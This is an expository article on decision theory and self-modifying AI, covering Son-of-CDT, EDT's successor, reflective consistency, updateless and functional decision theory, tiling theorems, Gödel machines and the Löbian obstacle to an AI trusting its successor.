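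Becoming Son-of-CDT doesn't help, however early it happens. An agent cannot affect what its original code was, because the code existed before the agent first ran. Any prediction based on that code therefore depends on something outside the agent's causal future, whether the researcher stole the code that morning or found it in an archive years later. Son-of-CDT pays for the same reason CDT would. An agent using a logical decision theory can refuse to pay, because it treats its choice and the predicted choice as outputs of the same algorithm.

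A CDT agent could defend itself by destroying or encrypting every copy of its original code, since that would causally prevent anyone from reading it. This works only if nobody hostile already has a copy.

Another possible defence applies if the researcher makes the prediction by running the old code in a realistic simulation, because the AI may then be unable to tell whether it is real or simulated. Suppose it thinks each is equally likely, cares about the real system's money, and expects its counterpart to decline the patch. If it is simulated, installing the patch prevents the virus and saves $100 million. If it is real, the patch increases the loss from $100 million to $150 million. The expected loss is therefore $75 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so CDT recommends the patch. With these figures, it does so whenever the AI assigns a probability above one third to being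 simulated.

That escape works only in some cases. The researcher might analyse the code without running anything that has the AI's experiences, and a simulated AI that cared only about its own money would have no reason to protect the real one. Carlsmith doubts that this kind of uncertainty can save CDT. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect twin in a distant room, where each can send the other $1 million or keep $1,000. CDT recommends keeping the $1,000.

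### Does the successor have a fixed form?

One objection to the 7 a.m. formula is that a CDT agent would build whichever successor produced the most of what it valued. Suppose a CDT paperclip maximiser can keep control, hand over to Son-of-CDT, or hand over to a logical decision theorist. The logical decision theorist seems to earn more money in problems that began before the handover, and money buys paperclips, so the maximiser should apparently hand over to it.

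That comparison is correct from the outside, but the CDT agent doesn't make it in the same way. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem filled the boxes before the handover. Choosing a successor can't change their contents, so under CDT a successor that takes both boxes always gets $1,000 more. The objection would work if the predictor scanned the new agent again and refilled the boxes, but then the correlation would have formed after the handover, and Son-of-CDT would also take one box.

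A better objection is that the choice of successor depends on the environments the agent expects. An agent may keep CDT if it expects no Newcomblike problems, and if it expects unfair problems, it may adopt whatever design they reward. Carlsmith says that self-modification can be rational "into any old thing" in the right circumstances, such as when a superintelligence offers millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio.

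Arbital describes a hypothetical being called Omicron that hits CDT agents with a sledgehammer regardless of what they choose. Omicron would give every CDT agent a motive to become something else, but no particular motive to become Son-of-CDT.

Even in fair problems, many programs could produce the behaviour the formula describes. With unlimited memory, a CDT agent might replace itself with a table listing the best response to every possible sequence of inputs, and the table could match Son-of-CDT's choices without containing any decision theory. A real machine would need a smaller program, and a CDT agent would weigh the computing resources a program uses along with its other effects. So the formula reliably predicts only the successor's choices, and only if the agent expects mostly fair problems and has enough computing resources for a program that handles them.

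### What EDT turns into

EDT is also unstable when an agent can rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate its weakness with *Evidential Blackmail*. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, and a scandal would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message explains these rules.

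After receiving the message, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before the message arrives, the expected losses look very different:

- a policy of paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- a policy of refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

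Choosing a policy at this earlier stage gives no evidence about the scandal, so EDT itself recommends rewriting the agent to refuse. A CDT agent would refuse from the beginning.

EDT's successor, son-of-EDT, differs from CDT's. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues informally that son-of-EDT tries to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with at the time of the rewrite, and doesn't cooperate with other agents merely because its own choices are correlated with theirs.

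Suppose two distant AI systems reason alike and are both about to choose successors. If one builds a successor that will help the other system, that is evidence that the other is doing the same, so EDT favours building it. Now suppose this successor later discovers that it reasons like a third AI whose behaviour was unrelated to its parent's choice. Building in help for the third AI would have given the parent no evidence that the third AI would help in return, so the successor has no such reason to cooperate with it. Finnveden expects the successor to keep looking for evidence about which agents its parent was correlated with, and to change whom it helps accordingly.

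Son-of-EDT and Son-of-CDT would therefore treat some old correlations differently. At t = 3 in the four-step scenario, an EDT agent regards its own decision as evidence about the other copy's, so it would leave behind a successor that cooperates. In Retro Blackmail, an EDT agent that hasn't yet learned whether the researcher will release the virus would install the patch, because installing it is strong evidence that the researcher predicted a refusal. A CDT agent would do the opposite in both cases.

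EDT's recommendations also depend on timing, because they change with what the agent knows. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, EDT favours leaving the $1,000 behind if the agent hasn't yet looked into the boxes, and taking it if the agent has. An EDT agent's final design may therefore depend on what it observed before the rewrite, just as a CDT agent's depends on what it could no longer influence by then.

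### Flaws that do not correct themselves

If AIs with different decision theories would each choose to keep the theory they have, then an AI's final theory depends partly on which one it starts with. In that case, decision theory is what Arbital calls a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, a property that can take different values, where an AI with any one of those values would, other things being equal, choose only successors with the same value.

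Goals are the standard example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee that people would die and he doesn't want that. His goals are as stable as a paperclip maximiser's, and neither has a reason to move towards the other's goals.

An AI that is improving itself should eventually notice and fix most of its defects, such as misunderstanding general relativity or crashing whenever it sees a picture of a dolphin, because they get in the way of almost anything it might want to do. But an AI that wants paperclips has no reason to change that goal, since wanting paperclips doesn't get in the way of making them. Arbital puts decision theory in the same category as goals, because Son-of-CDT and UDT both seem to be consistent under reflection. An AI with a decision theory that humans would consider bad may therefore have no reason to regard it as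 a fault. Arbital gives this as one reason why MIRI studied decision theory rather than computer vision.

This is like repeatedly rounding a number down to a whole number. Starting at 7.3 leads to 7, starting at 12.9 leads to 12, and rounding again changes neither result. The process always reaches a fixed point, but which one depends on the starting number. Some fixed points are decision theories nobody would recommend. Arbital notes that an agent that always chooses the first option in alphabetical order would keep that rule, since Alphabetical Decision Theory comes before both Causal and Logical Decision Theory.

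The argument is less certain for decision theories than for goals. Arbital says only that Son-of-CDT and UDT *seem* to be consistent, and both descriptions leave a lot for a programmer to fill in. The case that different starting points can lead to different decision theories is still fairly good, because it doesn't require a complete account of either theory, only one kind of problem in which the two give different answers and each answer is right by its own theory's standards. Retro Blackmail, which involves a prediction based on old code, is such a problem.

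### Values or priors?

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about how much convergence to expect. Some think decision theories are more like values than beliefs. On this view, intelligence helps an agent find out what is true but gives it no reason to switch from one stable decision theory to another. Their main evidence is that CDT and EDT have different successors.

Others find this implausible. They expect greater intelligence to make an AI reliably cooperate with its own copies, and they think the comparison with values suggests that it wouldn't. They prefer to compare decision theories with Bayesian priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing any evidence. Priors converge in classes, and these researchers expect decision theories to do something similar.

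Evidence brings some priors together but not others. Suppose one observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a coin has two heads, another thinks there is a 90% chance, and both think it is otherwise fair. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds of a two-headed coin by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves the first observer about 99.1% confident that it has two heads and the second about 99.99%. A third observer who began with a probability of exactly zero will stay at zero however many heads come up.

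In his comment on Carlsmith's essay, dxu similarly describes CDT as having "too dumb of a prior for even self-modification to save it". A CDT agent could watch a thousand people play Newcomb's problem and learn exactly how much richer the one-boxers became. It would still take both boxes if the predictor had already made its guess, because its rule for counterfactuals treats the prediction as unaffected by its choice, and no observation can change that rule.

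The comparison with priors is less reassuring than it may seem. Arbital gives priors as another example of a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, since a Bayesian agent wants its copies to have the same prior or an updated version of it. Observers with different priors come to agree because they see the same evidence, and rewriting their own code would not make them agree. Decision theories would converge in the same way only if something affected them as shared evidence affects beliefs.

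Incentives from future problems produce some convergence. In a fair Newcomb problem where the predictor scans the agent after the rewrite, Son-of-CDT and a logical decision theorist both take one box. An EDT agent's successor has the same incentive to take one box if its parent rewrote itself before the prediction. All three would also cooperate with exact copies of themselves made later. Agreement in these cases alone does not show that the systems have converged completely.

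Their differences concern correlations that already existed, or that the rewrite didn't cause. These differences may hardly ever affect an AI's choices if it rewrites itself early, nobody keeps its original code, and it never deals with distant agents that reason as it does. They could lead to large losses if its original code is widely available, if many systems share its design, or if it bargains with agents that can work out how it began. The AI might then expect to lose repeatedly and still have no reason, by its own standard, to change.

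## Is there a decision theory that would choose to keep itself?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) would choose to keep itself, at least in the idealised problems where researchers can prove results. CDT and EDT agents rewrite themselves because the standpoint from which they judge choices shifts, either as events move out of their control or as they learn more. A UDT agent judges every choice by the beliefs it had before it observed anything. That standpoint never changes, so the agent has no reason to constrain its later self. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) develops this idea into theorems under strong assumptions. Extending them to an agent with realistic limits on its thinking remains an open problem.

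There are practical reasons to want such a theory. *UDT1.01* (2024), a post on making UDT computable, points out that designers waste their work on a decision procedure if the AI will discard it as soon as it can. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* says that rewriting is itself risky for any AI whose present and future choices conflict.

### Choosing an algorithm's output

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, starts from the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, containing everything the AI remembers and perceives. It has to return an output, and Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z on input X.

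If S returned Y for input X, any program that runs S on X would get Y, and so, as a matter of logic, would any program that runs an equivalent algorithm written differently. Dai then treats the physical universe as another program, with S running inside it. If a predictor simulates the AI, S runs in both the AI and the simulation, so one choice of output determines what happens in both.

The AI doesn't know exactly which program describes its universe, so Dai gives it a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output, a component called the "mathematical intuition" assigns a probability to each of those ways. The AI returns the output with the highest expected utility.

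After seeing a coin land heads, an ordinary Bayesian agent stops considering worlds where it landed tails, but Dai's agent still counts what its response would bring about in those worlds. It uses the observation only to identify which input it is responding to.

It can still learn from evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an AI watches balls being drawn from an urn that started with five red and five white, and states the probability of red before each draw. After one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, the same as Bayesian updating gives. The answer it gives after a red ball doesn't affect its score in worlds where the first ball was white, so it can ignore those worlds.

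UDT and Bayesian updating can lead to different choices when events in one world depend on what the agent would do in another. The standard case is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a being called Omega predicts the agent perfectly and tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all of this.

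| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands on heads. Paying now costs $10 and gains nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, though before the toss an agent following either theory would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. A UDT agent pays without any rewrite because it still counts the $100 in the tails world. Demski and colleagues compare this to utilitarianism among the agent's possible selves, in which one self gives up $10 because another gains more.

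The same reasoning applies to threats. An agent may be safer if everyone expects it to retaliate against an attack. Once the attack has happened, retaliating only leaves the agent worse off, so a CDT or EDT agent would not do it. A UDT agent would still retaliate if it had judged the policy worthwhile beforehand.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in their 2017 paper of that name, is a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent also asks what would follow if its decision function returned a particular output for its present input. It differs mainly in how it finds the answer, which is by using something like a causal diagram with an extra node for the function's output. The agent sets that node to each possible value in turn and traces the effects through everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions. Demski and colleagues' version of UDT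 uses conditional probabilities instead of causal notions, as EDT does.

### Single choices and whole policies

UDT comes in two versions. An observation, *o*, includes anything the agent remembers, and a policy lists one response for each possible observation. π is the agent's own policy, *u* is utility, and E is the expectation under the agent's prior. "Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value.

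- UDT 1.0: π(o) = argmax, over actions a, of E(u | π(o) = a)
- UDT 1.1: π = argmax, over policies f, of E(u | π = f)

An agent using UDT 1.0 waits for an observation and then chooses the best response to it, as judged from the prior. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares whole policies once and follows the best one.

Dai at first assumed that good individual responses would add up to a good policy, but in 2010 he published a counterexample. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. It knows these payoffs throughout.

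Pressing green both times is obviously best, and UDT 1.1 finds that policy by comparing all four. Under UDT 1.0, the agent's choice depends on what it expects of its other self. Suppose it treats the two presses as independent and thinks the other one will be green with probability *g*:

- green is worth $10 × *g*
- red is worth $5 × (1 − *g*)

If *g* is below one third, red looks better. Both selves may reason this way, press red and end up with $5. *UDT1.01* compares such an agent to a team of players who share a goal but choose separately. Each player does the best it can given what the others are doing, but the team can still get stuck on a poor result. Here, the problem arose because the agent was told which attempt it was on. If the two requests had looked identical, UDT 1.0 would have had only one observation to respond to and would have chosen green for both.

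The remedy requires a lot of computation. Suppose an agent takes one of two actions at each step and then makes one of two observations. Over five steps, it could face 31 situations (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, one for each run of observations so far), which allows 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. Over ten steps, there are 1,023 situations and roughly 10³⁰⁸ policies. No computer could check them one by one, and *UDT1.01* argues that there is no general shortcut. For any policy, there is a conceivable environment that rewards only that policy and punishes every other, so an agent that must be ready for all environments has to consider every policy.

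McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates both versions in Dai's original terms. He adds that once a UDT 1.1 agent has made the enormous decision of which policy is best, it can look up its later actions and never has to calculate an expected utility again, as long as it remembers the policy.

### What the tiling theorems prove

A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. Demski and colleagues define this through trust between an agent's earlier and later selves. The earlier self trusts the later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later self. Demski's call for research partners, *Seeking Collaborators*, describes tiling as a useful filter because it rules out most existing decision theories.

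Proving that UDT passes requires a definition of self-modification. Demski and colleagues mark some actions as self-modifying, meaning that each forces the agent to respond in a particular way to one or more other observations. Each also has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, if the self-modifying action is a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is the robot convincingly pretending to do so.

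They can then take any policy that involves self-modification, replace each self-modifying action with its twin, and write the forced responses directly into the policy. The result, called the *effective policy*, produces the same outward behaviour without the agent altering itself. This works only if the modifications always succeed and don't undo one another in endless loops.

Theorem 1 shows that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Its only assumption is Policy Fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy are equally good. Some version of the fair-problem idea like this is unavoidable, since an environment could punish agents for staying as they are. The result follows because the effective policy of any self-modifying policy involves no self-modification, and by Policy Fairness the two are equally good.

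In counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent gains $45 on average by installing code that makes it pay. A UDT 1.1 agent gains nothing by installing the same code, because its existing policy is already worth $45.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so there is no later decision-maker for it to trust or distrust. They want theorems in which one agent can trust another without being able to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated this requirement, the *Vingean principle*, in 2013. A powerful AI will have to think afresh when it meets a new situation, so it can trust its future self only on general grounds.

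**Theorem 2** therefore covers UDT 1.0, which considers responses one at a time. It keeps the Policy Fairness assumption and adds another, Policy Coordination. Under Policy Coordination, if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, the agent must also judge each response in that policy to be at least as good as its own response to the same observation.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation. Fairness implies that its effective policy is just as good overall as its actual policy. Coordination then implies that the effective policy's response at that observation looks at least as good to the agent as the self-modifying action. That response involves no self-modification, so the agent cannot strictly prefer the self-modifying action.

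Policy Coordination excludes cases like the two buttons. An agent that expects its other self to press red follows a policy worth $5, because each press of green looks worse on its own. If it could press green the first time and force itself to press green the second time, it would get $10, so it would have a good reason to rewrite itself. UDT 1.0 can therefore recommend a step towards UDT 1.1, and Theorem 2 holds only where no such step would help. According to Demski and colleagues, the agent's trust in itself here rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

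**Theorem 3** is also about UDT 1.0, but it replaces that blanket assumption with five narrower ones:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** a self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless twin, on the supposition that the agent's policy already contains the forced response.
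- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** consider the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent expects at least as much from "whichever second response belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew which response that was.
- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the best second response taken by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose.

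The proof compares forcing a later response with leaving it open:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, forcing a response is worth the same as taking the harmless twin and supposing that the later response will be the forced one anyway.
2. That combination cannot be worth more than the best pair of present action and later response, where the present action is not a self-modification.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least the value of the best pair without knowing which later response belongs to it.
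4. By Action Coordination, the later response that UDT 1.0 would pick belongs to the best pair. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to pick it. The best action available now that is not a self-modification is therefore worth at least as much as forcing the response.

Suppose a robot can decide today how it will respond if it finds a bridge closed tomorrow. It judges the southern detour to be worth 8 and the northern one 6. If it trusts itself to choose the better detour, forcing itself to go south and leaving the choice open are both worth 8, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will mistakenly go north, leaving the choice open is worth only 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8, and it has a reason to force the choice. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this kind of doubt.

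Theorem 3 comes closer to satisfying the Vingean principle, since the agent reasons about its decision procedure without predicting each decision. Demski and colleagues still consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. They compare it to knowing exactly how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, whereas a real player may be confident only that the move will be good. They also describe the limits on self-modification as severe. They expect to be able to relax these limits, but not completely for an agent that learns, because it could never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

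The proof also nests one expectation inside another, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way to do this without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out. Demski and colleagues call all their results mathematical sketches.

Even without these reservations, the theorems would leave much of the question about convergence open. They show only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so it may be indifferent to doing so. That makes UDT reflectively consistent under the stated assumptions, but not reflectively stable. A UDT agent is still better placed than the satisficer that might drift into being a maximiser, because the UDT agent would accept only changes it considered just as good as staying the same. The theorems also cover only agents that already use UDT, so they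 don't show that an agent that started with CDT would have a reason to adopt it.

Two UDT agents may also behave differently, because every expectation in the theorems comes from the agent's own prior, whatever that is. An agent that began 95% confident that Omega's coin would land heads would value the policy of paying at 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50, so it would refuse. It would have no more reason to rewrite itself than an agent that started at 50% and pays.

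### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A UDT agent has to work out what would happen if its algorithm returned an output that it does not return. If the algorithm is deterministic, this supposition is mathematically impossible. For example, if the algorithm returns "refuse" on a certain input, then "the algorithm returns 'pay' on that input" is false in the same way as "7 is even". Researchers call such suppositions *logical counterfactuals*, and there is no accepted account of how to evaluate them.

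Classical logic doesn't help an agent evaluate actions it won't take, because it counts any conditional with a false first half as true. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent somehow proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing. It then takes the $5 because of this vacuous conditional.

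Dai acknowledged from the beginning that reasoning under logical uncertainty was an open problem, and his "mathematical intuition" stands in for a solution. McAllister's formal version treats the intuition as a function that someone must supply, without giving a way to construct it. FDT has the same gap. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output other than its real one, but don't explain how to calculate probabilities on that supposition. They list this as FDT's main open question. Schwarz wonders why the agent needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood at all, when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain action, an ordinary supposition that could be true or false.

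Demski and colleagues get around the problem by letting the agent be uncertain about itself. The agent refers to its own policy by name without knowing what the policy is, just as we can talk about "the winner of tomorrow's race" without knowing who will win. As long as the agent doesn't know whether it will pay, "I pay" has a probability between zero and one, and the agent can condition on it as usual. This fails for an agent that can predict itself. Once it is certain that it will refuse, "I pay" has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined under the standard definition.

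### A prior that has not had time to think

Descriptions of UDT usually assume a sensible prior. *UDT1.01* objects that this prior already contains an "absolutely massive amount of data" about the environment, with no explanation of where the data came from. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent knows from the start what Omega is, how well it predicts and what it pays. A real agent would have to learn which beings can predict it and which commitments are worth making. *UDT1.01* uses learning theory to argue that no method could do this in every possible environment, so progress requires restricting the environments.

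Limited computing power makes this worse, because a real reasoner has to work out the logical consequences of its beliefs over time, while a mathematically perfect one knows them all from the start. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a theory of how a limited reasoner can gradually make its mathematical beliefs coherent. In that theory, the reasoner's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

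Under UDT, an agent does what it would have committed to at the start. Suppose Omega replaces the coin toss with a hard arithmetic question. Before thinking about it, an agent might arbitrarily give one answer a 1% or 99% chance. If it kept judging everything as it would have at that moment, it would still use that number after working out the answer.

Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to use what it learns by thinking whenever this does no harm. They illustrate this with another version of counterfactual mugging, in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If it sees ten heads in a row, the chance of another head is 11/12, or about 92%.

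If Omega's payment on tails depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, the agent should take them into account. Paying is worthwhile when the chance of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%, and the agent's estimate is slightly higher, so it should refuse. But Omega might instead base its payment on how likely the agent was to pay across all the runs of practice tosses it could have seen. The agent's response to ten heads then also affects what it would receive after other runs, so it should pay whichever run it has seen.

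In the first case, UDT behaves as if it had updated on the practice tosses, because its response to them has no effect elsewhere. A limited reasoner could perhaps treat its own calculations the same way and so recover from a bad starting point. Nobody knows how to arrange this, partly because of a more basic difficulty.

A policy assigns a response to every possible observation, but it's unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something merely by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as its observation. To compare policies, the agent would then have to assign a probability to each set of beliefs it might come to have. But at any given time, a logical inductor has probabilities for only a finite list of statements, and a statement describing all those probabilities would be much longer than anything on the list.

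Sam Eisenstat has proposed adding rules for these oversized statements, so that each change in the reasoner's beliefs again looks like ordinary Bayesian updating. The current rules are too permissive. For instance, they allow a reasoner to be certain that its beliefs will never change, so it gives any later change probability zero. The agent's knowledge of the effects of its actions would also need to cover these statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would make a version of UDT 1.0 possible for limited reasoners, but they expect the resulting theorems to be "still woefully unrealistic". In an earlier attempt in 2023, Martín Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT that they don't consider very good, and they didn't get a tiling theorem.

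### Work since March 2025

Demski followed these results with a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, also in 2025. According to Demski's writing notes (2025), Garrabrant had suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. In the first paper, self-modifications are a separate class of actions that always work as intended. In the second, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, and the agent assigns a probability to that. This is more realistic, since an AI could damage its reasoning by accident while doing something else. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski (2026) calls *Communication & Trust* an incremental improvement.

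Another manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the most demanding assumption in Theorem 3. It does not appear to have been peer reviewed, so its proofs need independent checking. It first argues that if the agent's estimate of its later choice is too low by at most some small amount, self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most that amount. This error does not grow through the rest of the proof. The manuscript then argues that an agent that learns from repeated choices can reduce its average error to zero.

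To reach that conclusion, it first assumes that the agent's response to one observation gives no information about its response to another. An example in the manuscript shows why this matters. One action gets 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other response, and an alternative gets 0.8 or 0.1, so the first action is better by 0.1 in either case. But if an agent that chooses the first action also gives the other response that yields 0.2, and an agent that chooses the alternative gives the one that yields 0.8, the alternative is better by 0.6.

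Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with taking both boxes corresponding to the first action. Assuming independence therefore removes the kind of correlations UDT is meant to handle. The manuscript offers two substitutes, which are to accept a more limited kind of optimality or to require the agent to try different actions. Neither fully deals with self-modification, because an agent whose long-run average error is zero can still make serious mistakes early on, and if it irreversibly rewrites itself because of one, it may never be able to correct it.

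Researchers have also continued older work on agents that accept a successor only if they can prove it safe. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that fails to prove itself safe by its own standard, then shows that a slight change to the setup lets the program trust itself again.

None of this yet applies to the systems that companies are building. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, covers tiling research and other formal work on self-modification. It leaves open how such guarantees could last when an AI based on a language model repeatedly changes how it improves itself. If the process that selects the next version has changed, any guarantee that held for the old process needs to be checked again.

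## Can an AI prove that its successor is safe?

An AI can in principle prove that a rewrite is safe before making it, but a theorem of mathematical logic stops it from fully trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Researchers have found partial workarounds, but none yet suits a realistic AI.

The hope is that a seed AI with Friendly goals would accept new code only with a proof that the code serves those goals, so that the goals survive any number of rewrites. In the post that introduced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that statistical testing cannot give this assurance, because each rewrite that passes a test still carries a small risk of disaster. If that risk were one in a thousand, an AI would have about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rewrites safely and a 0.005% chance for ten thousand. A proof adds no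 such risk if its axioms are true. Yudkowsky thinks proof may suit early rewrites in particular, because they happen inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. The starting software has two parts. One acts on the world, perhaps badly. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, the environment and a utility function. The usual utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

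u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present step, T is the machine's last step and E is the expected value. The searcher looks for a program and a proof that running it now would give higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which can replace any of the machine's code, including the searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that these rewrites are globally optimal, but only relative to the machine's axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching. If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues to search, so the utility of leaving the code alone already includes any better rewrite it might find later. A rewrite with higher utility than leaving the code alone is therefore also better than waiting for another one.

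The machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove worthwhile. Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss some provable ones too. In *AI reflection problem*, a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter doubts that the machine would make even one rewrite in a complicated world. It could easily prove that always pressing a lever is best if the lever gave the maximum reward, but its search might never end if the best strategy is uncomputable or the axioms are too weak to identify it. Another commenter points out that the machine could not even tentatively adopt RSA, a standard encryption method, without a proof that nobody can break it.

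According to a defence of the Gödel machine published by Serious Science, the design was always about expected reward. Researchers routinely prove theorems about expected rewards in worlds involving chance, and a machine with suitable axioms could do the same. This deals with uncertainty about the environment, such as whether it will rain. But the difficulty with RSA is uncertainty about mathematics, and the Gödel machine cannot assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

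### Replacing the proof verifier

In October 2004, Yudkowsky and Dai argued on the SL4 mailing list about whether a Gödel machine could replace its own proof verifier, the code that checks its proofs. Yudkowsky thought the machine would first have to prove that every statement the new verifier accepts is true. Dai replied that the purpose of a new verifier is speed, so the machine need only prove that the new verifier accepts the same theorems as the old one. This is easier because the machine can compare the two programs without showing that either is right.

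In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) objected that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If pressing a button gave a machine the equivalent of an electric shock, the machine would be worse off pressing it twice as fast. To count a faster verifier as an improvement, a machine has to assume its present verifier works.

He suggested a separate test for verifiers. A new verifier would have to accept only what the old one would accept, while the machine would judge the rest of its code by expected utility. But some parts of the design, such as the connection between the verifier and everything else, would have to stay fixed. That would weaken Schmidhuber's claim that the machine can rewrite all of itself.

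Dai thought a separate test was unnecessary because designers could choose axioms under which the only way to prove a new verifier better was to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs, but faster. Yudkowsky (2004) replied the next day and asked which axioms would do this, since he had never seen a formal system for proving theorems about the expected utility of a theorem prover. A commenter in the 2011 discussion added that the machine would have to assume its own consistency when it approved the new verifier. It could copy the verifier, but it couldn't show that a successor acting on the same assumption would do well.

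Even if Dai's plan works, it covers only new verifiers that are equivalent to the current one. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to be able to compare classical mathematics with intuitionistic mathematics, which rejects some classical forms of proof. Switching between them would change which proofs the AI accepts, so the new verifier would fail a test that requires it to agree with the old one.

Another commenter proposed a simpler machine, in which a fixed proof searcher rewrites only the program that acts on the world. But that program might still alter the searcher, so the searcher would have to reason about changes to itself.

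### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned this difficulty into an exact problem. Their agent reasons in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for arithmetic, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, meaning that it achieves the agent's goal. Suppose the agent is considering a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. To approve it, the agent would like to reason as follows:

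1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Every action the successor takes will therefore be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. This shows only that the successor will have proofs, though a comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests that it should be enough. The agent also needs to know that those proofs lead to true conclusions, which is step 2. T cannot prove step 2 in general, even though the agent already relies on T for everything it does.

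The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. Writing □P for "T proves P", the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

So T can prove "If T proves P, then P" only if it already proves P. The argument uses a self-referential sentence S: "If T proves S, then P." Suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves S, it also proves □S, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. From S and □S it can derive P. T can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □S → □P.
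2. Adding □P → P gives □S → P.
3. This is what S says, so T proves S.
4. T therefore also proves □S, and it derives P from S and □S.

Now let P be "it is safe for the successor to pour acid on its own circuits". If T could prove step 2 for every action, it would prove P and also that every other action is safe. T would then be inconsistent if it could also prove that acid is dangerous. When P is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem gives Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

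The agent can check any particular proof in T that an action is safe and conclude that the action is safe. But it cannot establish in advance that this will work for every proof the successor might find, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

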